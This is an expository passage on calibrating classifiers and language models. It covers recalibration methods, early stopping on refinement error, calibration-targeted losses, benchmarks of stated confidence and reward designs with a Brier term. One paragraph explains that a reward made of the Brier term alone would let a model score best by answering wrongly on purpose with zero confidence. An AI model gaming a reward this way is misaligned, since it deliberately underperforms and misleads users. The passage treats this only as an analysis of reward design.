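*Spline calibration* fits a smooth curve, with a penalty for bending. *Ensemble temperature scaling* takes a weighted average of the original probabilities, the temperature-scaled ones and equal probabilities for all classes. *Structured matrix scaling* uses the same formula as the matrix scaling that failed in 2017 but penalizes large values in $W$ and $b$. The diagonal entries of $W$, its other entries and the offsets $b$ have different penalties, whose strength depends on the number of calibration cases and classes.

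The success of this last method corrects part of the 2017 conclusion. Flexibility was not the fault of matrix scaling, since the same number of fitted values works well with suitable penalties. The average changes for the 20 combinations of image classifier and data set with more than two classes, leaving out ImageNet, show what it adds:

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in ECE | Change in accuracy (points) |
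|---|---|---|---|
| Structured matrix scaling | −0.052 | −0.089 | +0.8 |
| Vector scaling | −0.048 | −0.085 | +0.6 |
| Isotonic regression, class by class | −0.042 | −0.073 | +0.2 |
| Temperature scaling | −0.041 | −0.086 | 0 |
| Histogram binning, equal-count | +0.051 | −0.067 | −10.9 |
| Matrix scaling without penalties | +0.101 | +0.042 | −4.4 |

Temperature scaling fits only one parameter, yet it achieves about four fifths of the largest improvement in the Brier score. It also remained among the top methods on ImageNet, where structured matrix scaling would need about a million parameters and was too slow to run.

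Correcting each class separately works when there are few classes. The class-by-class spline beat structured matrix scaling on more than half of the tabular problems with three classes, but did worse than matrix scaling once problems with four, five and six classes were included. General-purpose learning programs did worse than most methods designed for calibration, though one of them, CatBoost, improved when Berta and colleagues limited it to small decision trees and made its output rise with the original forecast.

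Ranking by the Brier score avoids the infinite or very large losses that the logarithmic score can produce. For example, on two-class image problems, isotonic regression improved the Brier score by 0.030 but worsened the logarithmic score by 0.23. Venn-Abers calibration, which avoids forecasts of exactly 0 and 1, improved the Brier score by 0.035 and the logarithmic score by 1.15.

Some of these rankings are less secure than they appear from the winrates. For classical two-class tabular models, quadratic scaling improved the Brier score by 0.0036 on average, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 0.0039, so the typical user of such a model may gain nothing. Berta and several of the same colleagues also devised quadratic scaling and structured matrix scaling, but the predictions and code are public, so anyone can check the results. Every method ran with fixed settings, which may have put those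 that need tuning at a disadvantage. The Brier score covers all the class probabilities, so someone who cares only about the top label might prefer a different method.

### Refine, then calibrate

Berta and colleagues conclude in *Rethinking Early Stopping* that training does not need to keep calibration error low if recalibration can remove it afterward with little computation. A network usually gets better on new data and then worse as it trains, so engineers save a copy after each epoch and keep the one with the lowest loss on held-out validation data. That loss is the sum of calibration error and refinement error, which may not reach their minimums at the same epoch.

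Suppose the validation loss develops like this:

| Epoch | Calibration error | Refinement error | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 60 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| 80 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.27 |

Ordinary early stopping keeps epoch 60, and perfect recalibration then lowers its loss to 0.20. Epoch 80 looks worst of the three before recalibration, but perfect recalibration would lower its loss to 0.17. Berta and colleagues found this pattern in a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, where the refinement error kept falling after the network started becoming overconfident.

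Their procedure has four steps:

1. After each epoch, fit a temperature on the validation set.
2. Record the validation loss after scaling. This estimates the refinement error, which is the loss that remains after the best possible recalibration.
3. Keep the epoch with the lowest recorded value.
4. Recalibrate that copy of the network.

The recorded loss includes any calibration error that temperature scaling cannot remove. A more flexible correction would remove more of this error but would also fit more noise. With only one number to fit, using the same validation cases to fit the temperature and measure the loss worked as well as using separate cases.

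The extra work per epoch is small. The logarithmic loss is convex in $\beta = 1/T$, so its slope changes sign only once. A program can find the minimum by repeatedly halving the interval that contains the sign change, and thirty halvings are enough.

### How much it helps

Berta and colleagues trained two kinds of network ten times on each of three image collections. They applied temperature scaling at the end in every case, so that only the choice of epoch differed. The table gives the average logarithmic score on the test images:

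| Network and data | Stop on logarithmic loss | Stop on accuracy | Stop on refinement error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.161 | 0.155 | 0.154 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 1.015 | 1.001 | 0.983 |
| ResNet-18, house numbers | 0.120 | 0.124 | 0.119 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.123 | 0.122 | 0.120 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.798 | 0.791 | 0.771 |
| Wide ResNet, house numbers | 0.109 | 0.112 | 0.109 |

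The new rule lowered the loss by about 3% on CIFAR-100 and by 2 to 4% on CIFAR-10, but made almost no difference for house numbers. On CIFAR-100 the ECE also fell, from 0.019 to 0.016 for the ResNet-18 and from 0.020 to 0.016 for the Wide ResNet, but the Brier score barely changed, and the ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 73.2% to 73.0%. On CIFAR-10 the ResNet-18's Brier score fell from 0.080 to 0.074, but stopping on the unscaled Brier score lowered it by as much. Berta and colleagues suggest that simpler rule to anyone who does not want to fit a temperature every epoch, since sudden changes in calibration affect the Brier score less.

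They also tested the method on 196 tabular data sets with boosted trees and two neural networks, and used it to choose the training settings as well as the epoch. The method helped on most of the 65 data sets with at least 10,000 cases. The results were noisy on smaller ones because a validation set of a few hundred cases gives a poor estimate of the refinement error.

### Why the two errors part ways

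The separation occurs even in logistic regression, a simple classifier that gives probabilities. Berta and colleagues analyse two equally common classes with normally distributed features, means $\mu$ and $-\mu$, and the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$ (here $\mu$ is a list of numbers, not the base rate). The classifier computes a score $w^\top x$ from the features $x$, where $w$ holds one weight per feature, and treats this score as the log-odds.

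The direction of $w$ determines how well the score separates the classes, and its length determines how extreme the probabilities are. To make this exact, let $w^*$ be the ideal weights and define

$$\text{expertise} = \frac{w^\top \Sigma w^*}{\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma w}}, \qquad \text{confidence level} = \sqrt{w^\top \Sigma w}.$$

Multiplying $w$ by a positive number changes the confidence level but not the expertise. The refinement error depends only on the expertise, and falls as the expertise rises. The calibration error is zero when the confidence level equals the expertise. In the earlier example with scores centred on 4 and −4 and a variance of 16, the confidence level is 4 and the expertise is 2, so halving the weights calibrates the classifier. This is the same as temperature scaling with $T = 2$, which in this model removes all of the calibration error without changing the refinement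 error. If one class is more common than the other, the correction also needs an intercept.

Training does not force the two quantities to be equal. Logistic regression usually includes a penalty on large weights, and changing its strength affects both the length and the direction of $w$. Berta and colleagues calculated calibration error and refinement error for very large problems with a fixed ratio of features to training cases, and found that the two are usually lowest at different penalty strengths. The strength that minimizes total loss lies between them.

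In one example, with half as many features as cases and a lowest possible error rate of 10%, choosing the penalty by refinement error and then recalibrating lowers the logarithmic loss by 2%. Simulations with 2,000 cases closely matched this calculation. In other settings the reduction reaches 25%. As the penalty weakens, calibration error usually reaches its minimum before refinement error if most features are about equally informative, as it does over the training epochs of image networks, but refinement error reaches its minimum first if a few good features are hidden among many poor ones.

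### Losses that target calibration

Other researchers have tried to train networks that need no correction. *Label smoothing* is the oldest of these methods. With two classes it might replace the training targets of 1 and 0 by 0.95 and 0.05. If the true probability of a class is $p$, the forecast with the lowest expected logarithmic loss is then

$$0.95p + 0.05(1-p) = 0.05 + 0.9p,$$

which is 0.77 when $p$ is 0.8. Label smoothing thus makes the score improper. It rewards forecasts that are slightly too timid, in the hope of offsetting the network's tendency to be too bold. Whether the two cancel depends on the network, and the underconfident image classifiers of 2021 were those trained with label smoothing.

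Several other training methods also discourage extreme confidence. *Focal loss* multiplies the logarithmic loss by $(1-p)^\gamma$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives the correct class and $\gamma$ is a chosen number, so images with high $p$ contribute little to the loss. *MMCE* adds a penalty based on an estimate of the calibration error itself. *Mixup* trains the network on blends of two images with correspondingly blended labels.

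Hebbalaguppe, Shastry and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration*, compare such losses for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and on an imbalanced version in which some classes have far fewer images than others. The ECEs, with 15 bins and averaged over three runs, were:

| Training method | CIFAR-100 | Imbalanced CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic loss | 0.060 | 0.217 |
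| Label smoothing | 0.110 | 0.092 |
| Margin-based label smoothing | 0.048 | 0.084 |
| MMCE | 0.087 | 0.259 |
| Mixup | 0.055 | 0.061 |
| Focal loss with a calibration penalty | 0.057 | 0.113 |
| Adaptive focal loss | 0.160 | 0.290 |

On the ordinary data, three of the six alternatives worsened calibration and three improved it slightly. On the imbalanced data, where the standard network was much more overconfident, four of the six improved calibration greatly.

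Hebbalaguppe and colleagues argue that calibration losses often damage refinement, which they measure by the *AUC*, the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one. Their results support this only partly, since on each data set two of the six methods had a lower AUC than the standard loss and the other four had an equal or higher one. The AUC depends only on the order of the confidences, so it can stay the same when a proper score would change.

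Their own method trains in two stages. It first trains the network to place images of the same class close together in its internal representation and images of different classes far apart. It then freezes this representation and trains a classifier on top of it with one of the calibration losses. On ordinary CIFAR-100, this lowered the ECE in eight of ten pairings with existing methods, but with mixup it raised the ECE from 0.055 to 0.270. Accuracy usually rose too, and higher accuracy by itself tends to lower the ECE.

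In the comparison, temperature scaling appears to raise the ECE on the imbalanced data from 0.217 to 0.283, which is hard to reconcile with other findings on recalibration. Accuracy also falls, from 47.6% to 45.4%. Temperature scaling cannot change accuracy, so the two rows must describe different networks, and the difference in ECE is little evidence of the correction's effect.

A more serious objection to calibration losses is that their advantage may disappear once every network is recalibrated in the same way. Berta and colleagues report that Wang, Feng and Zhang showed in 2021 that changing the training loss can improve calibration before recalibration but not after it. This would make sense if the losses mostly lower the network's confidence, since temperature scaling can do that after training.

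Ray and Srivastava (2026) similarly conclude in *VOLTA* that auxiliary losses do surprisingly little for calibration. Their network uses only the ordinary logarithmic loss and temperature scaling, and it reached an ECE of 0.010, against 0.044 to 0.102 for ten other methods. But most of those ten are ways of estimating uncertainty, such as averaging several networks or switching off random parts of one, rather than training losses designed for calibration. The ten also include temperature scaling, so VOLTA's advantage must come partly from its different design. A direct test would train the same network design with and without each auxiliary loss, recalibrate both versions, and compare their Brier scores.

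## Confidence stated by language models

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next *token* (a word or piece of a word) and writes by drawing tokens one after another. These probabilities are forecasts of text, but a user usually wants to know whether the answer is right. Several methods turn a model's output into a forecast of correctness, but they do not all forecast the same event.

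| Kind of confidence | How to get it | Event it forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Option probability | List the options by letter and read off the probability of each letter | This option is the right one |
| Probability of "true" | Show the model an answer and ask if it is true or false | This answer is right |
| Agreement | Ask the question many times and count matching answers | Another attempt would give the same answer |
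| Stated afterwards | Ask for a percentage after the answer | The answer just given is right |
| Stated beforehand | Ask for a percentage before the answer | The model will get this question right |

Answer options must be labelled with letters for a model's probabilities on them to be useful as a measure of confidence. Without the letters, a model may split its probability between wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", so that neither wording's probability reflects how likely the answer is to be right.

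Agreement among a model's repeated answers measures how consistent the model is. It can be used to forecast whether an answer is correct only if we assume that answers the model repeats are more often right. This assumption can fail, because a model can give the same wrong answer ten times out of ten.

Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, stress the difference between a model's confidence before it attempts a problem and its confidence afterward. Suppose a model solves a problem on 7 attempts out of 10. Before an attempt, the best forecast is 0.7, with an expected Brier loss of 0.21. After the attempt, the model has a solution to check. If it could always tell whether that solution was correct, it could forecast 1 or 0 accordingly, and the loss would be zero. The later forecast can be more refined because it uses more evidence.

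### Early findings, 2020 to 2023

Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, tested T5, BART and GPT-2, three of the stronger models of the time, and found their probabilities on question answering poorly calibrated. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found much better calibration in Anthropic models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models' reliability curves lay close to the diagonal. ECE fell as models grew, and fell further when the prompt included a few solved examples. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration much worse.

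Kadavath and colleagues then had the models judge their own answers, which was harder than judging answers written by people. Without examples in the prompt, the probability the models assigned to "true" stayed near 50% for typical answers. Adding examples mainly improved the calibration of this probability. Showing the models five of their own attempts first made them better at judging short answers.

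Researchers trained a language model with an extra output that forecast, before the model answered a question, the probability that it would answer correctly. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and used the share that were correct as the training target. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.151 on new trivia questions. On a story-completion task they were uniformly low and scored 0.431, worse than the 0.25 that results from always forecasting 0.5. Adding that task and two others to the training data lowered the story-completion score to 0.108. Forecasting skill therefore transferred only partly to new kinds of question, and calibration transferred worst.

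In the same period, researchers noticed that *post-training*, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant, made calibration worse. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described the best-known case, in which the pretrained model's probabilities for the options in multiple-choice questions were well calibrated but became less so after post-training. Kadavath and colleagues had seen the same problem in models trained with human feedback, but a single temperature of 2.5 largely corrected it on three sets of questions. The miscalibration was therefore mostly overconfidence, which temperature scaling can remove.

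*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. Answers to which it gave a probability of about 0.96 were right 93% of the time, compared with 55% for answers to which GPT-3.5 gave a similar probability.

### Why post-training can break calibration

Pretraining minimizes the logarithmic score, which is strictly proper, on the next token. Suppose that, given the information available to the model, A is the right answer to a question with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. The expected logarithmic score is best when the model assigns these same probabilities to the two answers. Reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer instead favours answering A every time. This is right 70% of the time, while drawing A and B in proportion to their probabilities is right only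 $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$ of the time. As the model learns to put all its probability on A, its token probabilities and the agreement between its sampled answers rise to 1, while its accuracy is 0.7.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tested this account by grouping sampled answers by meaning and checking whether agreement among them matched accuracy. Pretrained models were well calibrated, even those with a billion parameters or fewer. Among three versions of Mistral-7B, the two trained with a proper loss (the pretrained model and one fine-tuned on example answers) were better calibrated than the third, which was trained further on pairs of preferred and rejected answers with a loss that is not proper.

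Step-by-step reasoning could also make a model less calibrated. In the paper's theory, a model is calibrated if it can predict the distribution of its own answers before it starts writing. This may be harder with step-by-step reasoning, because the answer depends on steps the model has not yet written.

### Models of 2025 and 2026

Most recent models reason at length before they answer, which makes some of the older methods less practical. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* that repeated sampling takes a lot of computation when each attempt runs to thousands of tokens. The probability of the final answer's tokens is also of little use, because the model has usually reached the answer during its reasoning and then only copies it out. In an experiment in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues,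 2025), this probability had an ECE of 0.36. Stated confidence is therefore the usual choice.

The confidence that language models state is usually too high. Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, had models judge scientific claims, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.235. They reduced this to 0.129 by combining two other signals: how strongly the model's token probabilities favoured one verdict, and how coherent its explanations were when it had to assume first that the claim was true and then that it was false.

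*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question answering by models from six labs, found that the models routinely stated 90 to 100% confidence but were right far less often. GPT-5.6 Sol put almost all its answers in that range, while Fable 5's stated confidence varied more.

Some models do better. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) gave fifteen models and one human tester questions of several types, some of them unknowable. Claude Opus 4.6 had a Brier score of 0.103, and the human had 0.105 with 70.5% of answers right. The human would have scored 0.208 by stating 70.5% every time, so the human's confidence must have separated right answers from wrong ones quite well. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing among four options and stating 25%. The most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 82.7% of the time but did not have the best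 Brier score, even though higher accuracy usually makes a low Brier score easier to get.

### Humanity's Last Exam, then and now

The most widely reported calibration figures come from a set of very hard questions that Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, collected from academic experts. Each model gives an answer and a percentage. The organisers report a *root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error*, which *TCSAlgBench* (2026) also uses for models' confidence that a verifier will accept their proofs. In the notation used for ECE,

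$$\text{RMS error} = \sqrt{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,(\bar{y}_b-\bar{x}_b)^2}.$$

Squaring gives large gaps more weight, so with the same bins the RMS error is never below the ECE.

In early 2025, calibration errors ranged from 73% for DeepSeek-R1 to 89% for GPT-4o. They have since fallen a long way, but higher accuracy lowers this error, as it does the ECE, even for a model that always states 100% confidence. The last column below gives the error of such a model. The figures come from Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard of August 2025, an encyclopedia article that reproduces Scale's figures for February 2026, and Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard of late November 2026.

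| Leaderboard entry | Accuracy | RMS calibration error | Error if always 100% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025, least accurate | 2.7% | 89% | 97% |
| August 2025, most accurate | 25.3% | 50% | 75% |
| August 2025, lowest error | 20.3% | 34% | 80% |
| February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.9% | 50% | 54% |
| November 2026, most accurate | 54.8% | 39% | 45% |
| November 2026, second | 46.5% | 20% | 54% |
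| November 2026, third | 46.4% | 51% | 54% |

The second and third entries of November 2026 are almost equally accurate, but one has an error of 20% and the other is barely better than a model that is always certain. Some developers' models, then, do express doubt on these questions. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) had already reported significantly lower errors for those two models than for their predecessors. But the most accurate model of November 2026 has a lower error than its August 2025 counterpart mainly because it gets more questions right, and its advantage over a model that is always certain is smaller.

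The exam makes the errors look worse than they would on ordinary questions. A question could be included only if several leading models of the time failed it, which inflates the early figures most. Some of the official answers are also wrong. An investigation by the research organisation FutureHouse suggested that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong.

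*HLE-Verified* (2026) measured the effect of faulty questions by correcting them. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 40% to 48% on the full set, and its calibration error fell from 56% to 49%. On the revised questions alone, accuracy rose from 19% to 49% and the error fell from 74% to 45%. In both cases the error fell by almost as much as accuracy rose, as one would expect from a model that is nearly always sure of its answers. The error on the full set was still 49% after the corrections, so faulty questions explain only a modest part of the overconfidence there.

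### Putting a proper score in the reward

Developers usually train reasoning models by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. Damani and colleagues subtract the Brier loss of the stated confidence from this reward. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right and the model states $q$, the expected reward is

$$p - \bigl[(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)\bigr] = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

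Say a model can choose between an answer with a 60% chance of being right, one with a 30% chance, and one that is certainly wrong:

| Answer | Stated confidence | Expected reward, right or wrong only | Expected reward with Brier term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% chance | 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 60% chance | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 30% chance | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Certainly wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the ordinary reward, the model's best answer receives an average reward of 0.60 whatever confidence it states, so training does not encourage it to express doubt. With the Brier term, stating a confidence of 0.6 gives a higher average reward than stating certainty. Choosing the answer most likely to be correct is still the best policy, because when the stated confidence equals the probability $p$ that the answer is correct, the average reward is $p^2$, which rises with $p$.

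Both terms are necessary. With the Brier term alone, the honest 60% answer would score −0.24 and an answer certain to be wrong would score 0, so a model could do best by answering wrongly on purpose and stating zero confidence. The logarithmic score has the same fault even with the reward for right answers added, because the 60% answer then scores $0.60 - 0.67 = -0.07$ and a deliberate mistake still scores 0. A larger reward for right answers lowers the probability below which a deliberate mistake scores better, but never to zero, because the logarithmic score is unbounded. Damani and colleagues prove that any bounded proper score avoids this fault if the reward for right answers is large enough.

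They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. In two thirds of the questions they had removed one or both of the paragraphs that held the answer, so the model often had good reason for doubt. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other sets:

| Training | Accuracy | AUC | Brier score | ECE | Accuracy, other sets | ECE, other sets |
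|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Ordinary reward, separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward with Brier term | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

With the ordinary reward, the Brier score and the ECE both equal the error rate, which means the model stated about 100% confidence in nearly every answer. Its ECE on the training task improved from 0.53 to 0.37 only because it got more answers right. On the other sets, accuracy hardly changed and the ECE got worse.

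The Brier term lowered accuracy by about one point and nearly eliminated the calibration error on the training task. The gain in discrimination was smaller. A constant confidence of 62.1% would have given a Brier score of 0.235, and the trained model's score of 0.21 is only about a tenth lower. On unfamiliar questions, the model's ECE was still high at 0.21, and its confidences in contradictory answers to the same question sometimes added up to more than 1.

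On mathematics problems, the Brier term lowered the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 and left accuracy at about 73%. A separate confidence model matched that ECE and had a better AUC (0.78 against 0.67), though it requires running a second large model. The AUC gap closed when the first model was given examples of reasoning about uncertainty before reinforcement learning, but its accuracy on other kinds of question fell to 43.8%, below the pretrained model's.

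Most of the improvement in calibration came from adding the Brier term to the reward. When Damani and colleagues only prompted the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty, its ECE on the original task fell from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier term had an ECE of 0.09 even without writing this analysis.

### Which outcome to train on

Later methods change what the stated confidence has to match. During training, the model attempts each question many times, so the target can be the result of one attempt (1 for success, 0 for failure) or the share of attempts that succeeded. In Finlay and colleagues' CALIBER, the model states one confidence before reasoning, which is compared with the share, and another after answering, which is compared with the result of that attempt.

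The choice of target matters more for the later forecast. If a model solves a question on 30% of attempts and its final confidence is scored against that share, it learns to state about 0.3 whether the attempt was right or wrong. It then ignores any information it gained by working through the problem. For the earlier forecast, both targets have the same optimum, because single results average out to the success rate and the Brier score is proper. Using the share instead of single results just reduces the noise.

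For a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, CALIBER's ECE was 52.5% lower than the best single-confidence method's, and its accuracy was within 2.1 points of the best. It also had the best ECE and Brier score on two of three unfamiliar datasets. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the reward with the Brier term but also has the model state its confidence in its reasoning. Published experiments of this kind mostly use small open models, so they do not establish how much the largest commercial models would gain.

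### Separating right answers from wrong ones

Two models that are each right 70% of the time can both have an ECE of zero, even if one states 0.7 on every answer and the other states 0.9 on half its answers and 0.5 on the rest. Only the second model's confidence helps a user decide which answers to check. The first model has an AUC of 0.5 (counting ties as half) and a Brier score of 0.21, while the second has an AUC of 0.74 and a Brier score of 0.17. Papers on language models therefore report the AUC, often called "AUROC", beside the ECE.

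Khanmohammadi and colleagues ran the largest comparison of confidence estimators for reasoning models, on 347,496 answers from six open models in medicine, finance, law, mathematics and general reasoning. They trained more than ten kinds of estimator to predict whether a model's answer was correct, using its text or internal activations. The best AUC was only 0.672 and the best ECE was 0.148, and no estimator achieved both.

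The theory does not require what they call a persistent trade-off between discrimination and calibration. A strictly increasing recalibration function could lower the ECE of the best discriminator without changing its AUC. The more likely obstacle is that the test questions came from different data sets than the training questions, so a correction fitted on the training questions may not suit the test questions. The low AUC is harder to fix, because recalibration cannot supply missing information.

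### Scoring confidence by the decisions it supports

The ECE and the AUC leave open how much a user gains by acting on the confidence. Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *The ACUTE Protocol*, propose a score called EURO, for "expected utility renormalized by the oracle". A user trusts an answer if its confidence is above a threshold $t$, which is high when acting on a wrong answer would be costly. Rejecting a right answer costs $1-t$ and trusting a wrong one costs $t$, the same regrets as those of the grower deciding whether to cover a crop. If a share $a$ of the answers is right,

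$$\text{EURO}(t) = 1 - \frac{\text{average regret at } t}{(1-t)\,a + t\,(1-a)}.$$

The denominator is the regret of a user who gets every decision wrong, so EURO ranges from 0 to 1. AUC-EURO is the average of EURO over all thresholds.

Subramani and colleagues give the example of a model that is right half the time. If it states a confidence of 0.5 for every answer, its ECE is 0 and its AUC-EURO is 0.75. If it states 0.75 for every right answer and 0.25 for every wrong one, it separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly and its AUC-EURO is 0.94, but its ECE is 0.25.

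AUC-EURO corrects a fault in ranking by ECE, but the Brier score already does so. The regret averaged over all thresholds with equal weight is half the Brier score. When half the answers are right, the denominator is always 0.5, so AUC-EURO is 1 minus the Brier score (0.25 and 0.0625 in the example). At any other accuracy, it weights the thresholds differently but is still a proper score for a fixed set of answers. If 90% of the answers are right, thresholds near 1 count nine times as much as thresholds near 0.

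EURO is more useful at particular thresholds. Subramani and colleagues averaged results over six language models, for multiple-choice questions and for *tool calls*, where a model writes a command for other software:

| Confidence | Task | Smooth ECE | EURO, low thresholds | EURO, high thresholds | AUC-EURO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw token probability | Multiple choice | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
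| Kernel regression | Multiple choice | 0.07 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Classifier on late-layer activations | Multiple choice | 0.07 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Raw token probability | Tool calls | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Kernel regression | Tool calls | 0.02 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Classifier on late-layer activations | Tool calls | 0.07 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

The raw probabilities have similar calibration errors on the two tasks, but they lead users to trust too many wrong answers at high thresholds on multiple choice and to reject too many right ones at low thresholds on tool calls. The problem on tool calls probably arises because the probability of a long output is the product of many token probabilities, which makes it very small. For tool calls, the classifier on activations also leads to better decisions than kernel regression, even though its calibration error is higher.

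Comparing two language models by AUC-EURO is riskier, because the score's weights change with the model's accuracy. A model that gives its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer does not separate right answers from wrong ones, yet it scores 0.75 if it is right half the time and 0.86 if it is right 90% of the time. Subramani and colleagues define the score for comparing estimators on the same model's answers, which avoids this problem.
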